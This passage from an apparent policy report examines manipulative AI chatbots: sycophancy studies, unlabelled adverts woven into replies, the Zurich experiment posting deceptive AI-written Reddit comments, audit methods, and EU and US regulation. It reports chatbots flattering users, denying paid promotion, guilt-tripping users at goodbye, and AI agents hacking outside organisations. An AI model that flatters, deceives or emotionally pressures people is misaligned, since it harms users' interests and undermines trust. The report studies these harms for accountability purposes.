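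A rival company could try to sell a franker chatbot, but customers who want frankness would have trouble telling whether they were getting it. In the preprint, participants described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective or unbiased about equally often. Part of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers, such as a friend who never receives an apology they are owed, and who have no subscription to cancel in response.

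Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. This is probably right for moderate flattery, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed a chatbot less when it flattered them more than usual. The results are compatible because the flattering chatbot in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. Competition may therefore prevent extreme flattery while leaving the usual level in place.

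### Adverts that users took for advice

Users can also approve of an answer because they don't know why the chatbot gave it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT that worked adverts into its replies. They asked 179 people in the United States to use it for tasks such as planning meals, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some participants saw no adverts, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw adverts with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

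In the groups that received adverts, 67 to 88 per cent of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were adverts. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned two companies offering online courses because they were popular and trustworthy. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated replies with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than replies without adverts. Some participants mistook the advertisers' links for references.

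About half of the people who received labelled adverts did not notice the label, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Roughly 18 people instead asked the chatbot about the adverts or told it to remove them. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

Opinions became much harsher once the researchers raised the subject. Participants called the adverts manipulative and intrusive, and some felt tricked. One objected that the chatbot had promoted Canva, a design tool, in a teacher's cover letter, where a prospective employer would have read it as the teacher's own words.

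Each group had only about 30 people, so the finding of higher ratings for unlabelled adverts is tentative. The questionnaire also asked directly about manipulation, which may have prompted some of the complaints. On the other hand, Tang and colleagues excluded anyone who withdrew after learning of the deception, and those people may have been the angriest.

Most users seem to share a norm against hidden adverts, but a company that looked only at ratings could conclude that its users welcomed them. Better labels may not be enough, since they made little difference to what people chose in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

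### What people tell pollsters

In an Ipsos online survey of 1,085 US adults on 27 and 28 January 2026, 63 per cent said adverts in AI search results would make them trust those results less, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*. The survey took place less than two weeks before ChatGPT began showing adverts, so most respondents were predicting their reaction to something they had not yet seen there. The question was also about search results, and people may feel differently about adverts in a chatbot they confide in.

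Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* gives a more optimistic view of adverts. The research firm questioned 409 online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada in early February. It expects the "vast majority" to accept some adverts in exchange for a free service, but says much depends on whether people can ignore the adverts and believe the answers remain unbiased. Forrester did not weight the sample to represent the three countries, so this is an informed forecast rather than a measure of public opinion.

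In May 2026 the market research company Zappi surveyed 1,000 people in the United States who already used AI assistants. A quarter said they would let an assistant remember their conversations but not use them to target adverts, according to Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*. Meta, however, did not let users of its AI assistant opt out of targeted adverts, according to Johnson (2026), *I’m one of America’s top pollsters and I’ve got a warning*.

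Surveys of behaviour give some idea of which emotional uses of chatbots people accept. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. People can do these things and still disapprove of a chatbot that tries to make them dependent. But because these uses are so common, embarrassment alone is unlikely to keep many people away from companion apps.

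### Norms within professions

Marketers, political consultants and developers often know about hidden influence long before the public does, so their professional norms could prevent harm that users never notice. Their conduct suggests these norms are uneven. OpenAI's staff disagreed about letting Replika use its model, and few of the adverts that Pouryousef and colleagues examined in tools for AI agents were explicitly labelled.

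Conduct is only indirect evidence of a norm, however, because a marketer may believe in disclosure and still omit the label when a client insists. Academic researchers are easier to judge because their institutions write down the rules for experiments on people, but researchers may apply these rules loosely online. A 2021 study found that only 13.9 per cent of papers using Reddit data mentioned ethics review, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*. Some of the other papers may have had a review without mentioning it, and many only analysed existing posts.

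### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

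Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). For some comments, a second AI model first inferred the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers' prompt to this model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

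Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the experiment was one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The university's ethics committee had seen the plan beforehand and called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. But its recommendations were not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling participants, although the forum banned AI-generated comments.

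The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had finished, when they asked to inform the forum's members. According to one moderator quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the researchers were surprised by the hostile response and refused requests to apologise and to leave the study unpublished. In a note to the moderators, they did apologise for breaking the forum's rules, but they defended the experiment. After more than a month of argument, the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025.

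Forum members called the experiment "violating" and "shameful". Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, condemned it in a quote that The Atlantic used as its headline. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, argued that the study had damaged the forum because members could no longer trust that they were debating people. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members.

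### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that the subject's importance justified breaking the rules. People who meet a covert AI propagandist online don't know they are talking to an AI, so an experiment that disclosed the AI to participants would not show how people respond in that situation. The forum's members had also asked for arguments against their views. A team member read every comment before posting it, and the researchers said none advocated a harmful position.

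The studies by Cheng and Tang and their colleagues also misled participants, as many psychology experiments do, but those participants had agreed to take part and learned the truth at the end. The point about realism has some merit, because consenting may have made them more attentive than someone reading Reddit at home.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may do without consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the likely knowledge is worth it. They must then tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers need a school's permission to study its pupils. She thinks the fake trauma therapist probably made the study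 too risky, though she admits a committee might not have foreseen it.

The invented identities also weaken the results. The AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters at changing people's views, according to Horizons. But a story of surviving rape can persuade by itself, so this figure doesn't separate the model's skill at argument from the effect of false testimony. Some of the human commenters may have used AI too. The researchers never published a full paper, so outsiders can't properly check either problem.

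### A norm without an enforcer

Almost everyone who learned of the experiment agreed that the researchers should have asked for permission, but none of them had the power to stop it.

| Who objected | What power they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Advice only | Recommended changes before the study and promised stricter reviews after it |
| Forum moderators | Could ban accounts once they knew about them | Exposed the study and complained to the university |
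| Reddit | Could ban accounts and take legal action | Banned the accounts after the study and announced "formal legal demands" |
| University | Could discipline its staff, but said it could not block publication | Gave the lead researcher a formal warning |

At first the university also defended the work, telling the moderators that it yielded important insights at minimal risk. Within days of the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The university said this was their own choice, though by then Reddit was threatening legal action and a member of the team had reported dozens of death threats. Public anger therefore achieved what the committee's advice had not, but only after the researchers had deceived people, and it was harder to control than a formal penalty.

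People could get angry about the experiment only because the researchers disclosed it. Scientists are supposed to tell people afterwards that they deceived them, and this norm worked, though late. A political consultant who ran the same accounts would have no such duty and good reason to keep quiet. Reddit did not know about the experiment until it was over, so the same accounts could have kept posting for a client.

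The ethics committee said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Its September guidance for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), requires consent in principle and an immediate explanation after any deception. It does not mention asking a forum's moderators, though the university may have set such a rule elsewhere.

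### When attitudes and behaviour differ

People's stated disapproval of AI has not stopped them from using it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, including roughly a quarter who use them daily, yet more expect AI to affect them negatively than positively. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of the survey's 5,119 respondents did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly. A company that tracked only its user numbers would see little sign of this distrust.

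The 63 per cent who told Ipsos that adverts would lower their trust may likewise keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI's own measures of trust, which may be unreliable, suggest that people misjudged how they would react. People can also trust a product less but keep using it because it is free and has their old conversations.

Behaviour is not necessarily a better guide than survey answers to what people want. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, visit counts include the impulsive self's choices, while survey answers are more likely to come from the reflective self. Tang and colleagues' participants rated the hidden adverts well only while they didn't know about them, so their later objections are better evidence of what they would accept.

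What people give up to avoid adverts would show more about how much they mind them than a poll or a count of visits would. OpenAI already lets free users avoid adverts by accepting fewer daily messages. The proportion who do so, among those who know about the option, would be useful evidence.

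## Audits and the rules that compel them

Institutional audits can answer many questions that surveys and experiments leave open, because auditors examine how a company makes its decisions as well as what its product does. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could look up how many free users have accepted fewer messages to avoid adverts.

### How an audit differs from a model test

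In an institutional audit, researchers check an organisation's decisions, records and controls. The records include the results of model tests, in which researchers prompt a model and score its replies. A power plant that generates electricity reliably but pollutes the area around it would pass an inspection that measured only the electricity. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of such a plant to compare model tests with institutional audits.

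OpenAI could have learned from a sycophancy test in April 2025 that its new model flattered people. An audit could have found months earlier that no test with the power to block a launch covered flattery, and that finding would have applied to the next model too. But an audit can't measure how manipulative a model is. The quality of a company's paperwork doesn't determine whether its chatbot is harmful, so auditors need test results as well.

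### Auditing a companion app

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a five-stage audit for a company's own staff to carry out before a launch. The company that sells Ruth her chatbot, for example, could run this audit.

The auditors first set the scope by writing down what the product is for, what the company has promised and who might get hurt, and by looking at how similar products have behaved. In this case, they would learn that manipulative responses to a user's goodbye are common on companion apps. They also need a standard, such as a promise that the chatbot will never press anyone to stay, to call its begging a fault rather than just describe it.

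Next, the auditors identify and interview the people who shaped the product. Raji and colleagues recommend interviews because decisions that each look sensible to the person making them can cause harm together. At Ruth's company, different people chose the training ratings, the winning version and the bonus scheme. The auditors ask each person what the company's figures leave out. They also start listing the ways the product could fail and the effects of each failure, which engineers call a failure modes and effects analysis.

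Auditors then collect documents. If one is missing, they may require the product team to write it, but the gap is still worth reporting. Raji and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions can turn a checklist into box-ticking. Each question below, written for a chatbot company, therefore calls for an explanation and a supporting record.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Worrying answer |
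|---|---|---|
| Which figure decides whether a new version launches? | Test results and minutes from recent launch decisions | The return rate, every time |
| Who can stop a launch, and when did they last do so? | Approval rules, and a list of delayed or cancelled launches | Only the head of product |
| What do the product team's bonuses depend on? | Bonus plans and quarterly targets | Daily users |
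| What earns the model a higher score in training? | The reward signals, their weights and every change to them | Users' ratings, with no penalty for pressure |
| What happens when a tester objects? | Messages from the objection to the final decision | The messages stop without a decision |
| What does the company log about users' distress? | Logging rules, complaint categories and monthly counts | Only crashes and billing problems |
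| Who writes the system prompt, and who checks it? | Every version, with the names of those who approved it | Marketing writes it and nobody checks |
| Do public safety claims match internal results? | Each claim, beside the studies behind it | The company published only the flattering figure |

Written approval rules are weak evidence that a safety team can stop a launch, because the team may have a veto it has never dared to use. A list of delayed launches is better evidence, but an empty list is ambiguous, since every launch may have been safe. Auditors could look for a launch that the safety team opposed and see what happened. They should also choose which launches to examine themselves, because a company would naturally offer the best documented ones.

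In the fourth stage, auditors test the product, for example by saying goodnight to the chatbot from 300 accounts with different histories. If it never appeals to guilt, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such appeals in these conversations is below 1 per cent. They should also test the company's controls, for instance by tracing 20 randomly chosen complaints from the inbox to whoever could have acted on them.

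Finally, the auditors compare the results with the standard, rank the risks by likelihood and severity, and agree on repairs with the engineers. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how much of a fault is tolerable, but have no general answer. Ruth's company might decide not to release any version that pressures users in more than one in 1,000 goodbyes. Testing for that would take about 3,000 goodbyes. Some months later, someone has to check whether the company made the repairs.

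All the documents go into one file. Raji and colleagues take this idea from the medical device industry, where American law requires manufacturers to keep a record of how they designed a product. Georgetown Law asked who at OpenAI authorised the April release, and such a file would have shown this.

The procedure is sensible, but evidence that it works is lacking. Raji and colleagues illustrated it with two imaginary clients, one that wanted a smile detector for photo booths and another that wanted a tool for predicting child abuse. They did not compare companies that used the procedure with companies that didn't.

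### What real audits have found

The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess the risks their services create, including through their algorithms and advertising, and an independent auditor must check their compliance. The company must correct any deficiencies the auditor finds, document what it did and undergo another evaluation (*Doing Audits Right?*, 2025). One of the four kinds of systemic risk listed in the Act includes serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, which should cover dependence on a chatbot.

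The risk assessments published so far are hard to compare. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed eight platforms' assessments published between August 2024 and January 2025. Regulators had given no guidance on method, so each platform used its own, except that Meta used the same one for Facebook and Instagram. Readers therefore can't use the assessments to judge whether TikTok or YouTube is more dangerous.

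Part of the reason is that the law never gives a single definition of systemic risk, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out. According to *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), the law also leaves open which rights a platform should put first and which indicators would show that it had infringed them. As a result, an auditor may end up checking that a platform has assessed its risks without being able to say whether the assessment was right.

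On 31 August 2026 the EU made ChatGPT the first chatbot on a list of digital services under closer legal scrutiny, according to AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). This is almost certainly the Digital Services Act's list. Newly listed services normally have four months to comply, so OpenAI's first risk assessment would be due around the end of the year and its first audit some time after that.

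Companies also commission reviews of themselves, and these can be unflattering. In 2018 Facebook published a review by the consultancy BSR, which concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. But the review came after the violence, and Facebook chose what to commission and when to publish the findings.

Outsiders who assess AI companies have mostly had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded seven of them on safety and gave none better than a C+. It found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, had a similar problem in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the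 office sent both companies formal questions about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. As far as is publicly known, nobody has published an audit of a chatbot company that answers the questions about bonuses and vetoes in the table above.

### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor sees

More independent auditors tend to have less access. Raji and colleagues note that outsiders can usually study only a model's outputs, while a company's own staff can see training data and earlier versions. Outputs can be enough to reveal a serious fault. They cite an external audit of commercial facial analysis that found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. But outputs can't show why a company released the product.

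| Who audits | What they can see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Nearly everything, if managers cooperate | Managers |
| A Digital Services Act auditor | Relevant data, premises and staff | The platform and the European Commission, then the public, with confidential parts removed |
| The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states | Staff, raw data and internal messages | A committee of attorneys general |
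| Researchers with test accounts | What any user sees | Anyone |

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into "reputation management". Hiring an outside firm only partly solves this. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform selects and pays its auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, restricts other work for the same client and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years, but an auditor who writes a harsh report may still lose next year's contract.

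The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ordinarily, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

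A regulator could copy the arrangement for chatbot companies by charging them a levy and assigning the auditors itself. The result might not fully carry over, because rechecking works best when there is a right answer. Two inspectors who sample the same chimney should get nearly the same reading, whereas researchers trying to identify a chatbot's manipulative tactics have agreed with each other only moderately.

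Agreed methods would help with that. Raji and colleagues cite surveys of tax audits in which a fixed, vetted procedure was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect the results. This is evidence that companies accept such audits, but it doesn't show that the audits are accurate. A standard set of conversations, a definition of pressure and a maximum rate for it would at least let two auditors discover that they disagree. But a company can train its model to pass a fixed test, so auditors would need to keep some of the conversations secret.

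### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Besides requiring checks, the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems outright. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which reduces the incentive to sell such systems. For a company with Meta's 2025 revenue, 7 per cent would be about $14 billion.

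The ban on manipulation in the European Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act covered only "subliminal" techniques. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final law also covers systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Covering unintended distortion matters for chatbots trained on users' approval. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that learns to manipulate people because manipulative tactics can exploit training on human feedback.

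A system breaks the main ban only if it meets all four conditions below. Ruth's chatbot serves as the example, supposing she lived in the EU.

| Condition | Ruth's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Met |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, since it plays on her guilt |
| These distort her behaviour by appreciably weakening her ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, since she could have closed the app |
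| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful |

The second condition can be met even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines excuse incidental manipulation only if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm, and Ruth's company took none. On the third condition, the guidelines accept that people may notice an attempt to influence them and still be unable to resist it. The company's own A/B test, in which more users returned to the version that begged, would help prove an effect.

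The case would probably fail on the fourth condition, significant harm, because Ruth's losses are fairly mild. Process harm alone never meets this condition. The Act doesn't define significant harm, but under the guidelines, authorities should weigh how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A begging chatbot with a million lonely users would therefore be easier to prosecute than one with a hundred.

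A second ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability or social and economic situation. The guidelines say that loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, though exploiting it may fall under the main ban. They also exclude lawful persuasion, and they don't treat advertising as manipulative in itself.

Under the guidelines, a companion app can lawfully use human-like emotion to be more engaging if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. An app that makes users emotionally dependent, with possible consequences such as suicidal behaviour, may be illegal. A company can't tell which of these describes its app unless it measures dependence. This gives it a legal reason to measure, but a company that never does so has no damaging figures for investigators to find.

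Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, criticised the draft article for using ambiguous terms and not specifying which techniques it covered. The guidelines address part of this criticism with dozens of examples, but they leave most hard cases to individual assessment. They also call for authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission announced that enforcement would start in August 2026. By early December, no authority appears to have announced a case against a chatbot for manipulation.

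European authorities may find other laws easier to use. Consumer law forbids misleading or aggressive practices likely to change an average customer's decision to buy, and the guidelines note that it does not require significant harm. A plea that leads Ruth to renew her subscription might count as such a practice. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy fined the maker of Replika €5 million under data protection law, in a decision that faulted the company's age checks.

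### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do so and names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. This helps explain why OpenAI restored manipulation to its own risk framework. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must satisfy the law in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

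The code targets institutional conditions more directly than the ban does. Signatories must say in advance what level of risk they will accept, assign responsibility for it within the company, report to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, let independent evaluators examine their models. These requirements produce several of the records an auditor would want. But the code describes manipulation mainly as influence over large populations or important decision-makers, so a company could follow it carefully and pay little attention to someone like Ruth.

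Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). Interviews and whistleblower reports could reveal problems that a company's written rules don't show, such as an objection that managers ignored.

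Regulators may lack the capacity to enforce these rules. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in October concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. They responded to the hacking incidents, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Work on manipulation has to compete for the same staff's time, and manipulation rarely produces an incident that makes the news.

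### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. This inquiry came closer than any other official inquiry to asking about incentives directly. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after a launch.

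The FTC's orders compel companies to answer but don't require them to change a product. The FTC issued them under a power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. Such studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It doesn't appear to have published any findings about companion chatbots yet. By the time a report appears, the companies may have replaced the models it describes several times. This delay is a bigger drawback than the expense and exposure of trade secrets that companies can object to, since the seven firms are large and can easily afford to answer, and the FTC can keep commercial details confidential.

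In September 2026 the FTC confirmed a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive conduct, and this investigation could end in penalties. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that neither CBS nor ABC News described the conduct. The investigation may therefore have little to do with manipulation.

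### California, New York and the other states

American states have moved faster. Twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most require the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and the company to protect minors and have a procedure for users in crisis.

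Disclosure is a weak remedy for manipulation. Ruth knows that she is talking to a program, and the plea works on her anyway. An early version of California's first law, SB 243, would have done more. It barred rewards at unpredictable intervals and other devices for encouraging excessive use, but legislators removed that part. The law does let people who suffer harm sue, so its enforcement doesn't depend on officials choosing to act.

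Under a law that California adopted in September 2026, chatbot developers must examine how their models could harm children, explain what they have done to remove those dangers and undergo an audit by an independent party (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). How well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone outside the company can read the results.

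New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, regulates the product itself. From 1 January 2027 it bars twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The categories include simulated emotions, flattery, sexual content and encouragement of suicide. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that feign sadness when young users leave and use guilt to prolong the conversation.

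That is the tactic used on Ruth, and New York's law would protect her from it only until she proved she was an adult. The definition covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, since it exempts only chatbots with narrow purposes such as customer service. A thousand guilt-inducing goodbye messages could cost $25 million if courts count each message as a violation, but would cost $25,000 if they count the feature as one.

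The new law isn't yet in force, and no penalty under the earlier New York law or SB 243 appears to be public. The larger actions against chatbot companies so far have been lawsuits by attorneys general, based mostly on older consumer-protection law.

### Cost, age checks and free speech

Ambrose (2026) objects that legislators are copying measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. The paper, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. States have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, and Ambrose expects a patchwork of rules that would complicate compliance without protecting children much. The concern about compliance costs is fair, and it applies most to small companies, which have fewer users to spread legal costs over. A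 single federal law would address it, but Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

Age checks also burden adults. New York requires companies to offer several methods, including at least one that doesn't need a government ID, and to delete the data afterwards, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. This reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't eliminate it. The alternative in Ambrose's paper is transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. Parental controls don't protect a child whose parents never use them, or an adult such as a widow.

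The free-speech objection is the most serious legal threat to the American laws. A ban on flattery or simulated affection regulates what a chatbot may write, and courts usually demand a stronger justification for that than for requiring a factual label. It is unclear whether the objection would succeed, because the judge in the Character.AI case only declined to accept it at an early stage. New York can argue that its law protects minors and regulates the design of a product.

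Courts can also block laws that require only assessments and audits, even though these laws leave a company free to release what it likes. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of an earlier California law that required online services to report how their designs might expose children to harmful content. It held that the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions on a controversial subject. California's new chatbot law may face the same challenge. The state's position is somewhat stronger this time because the companies would be assessing what their own models write rather than what other people post.
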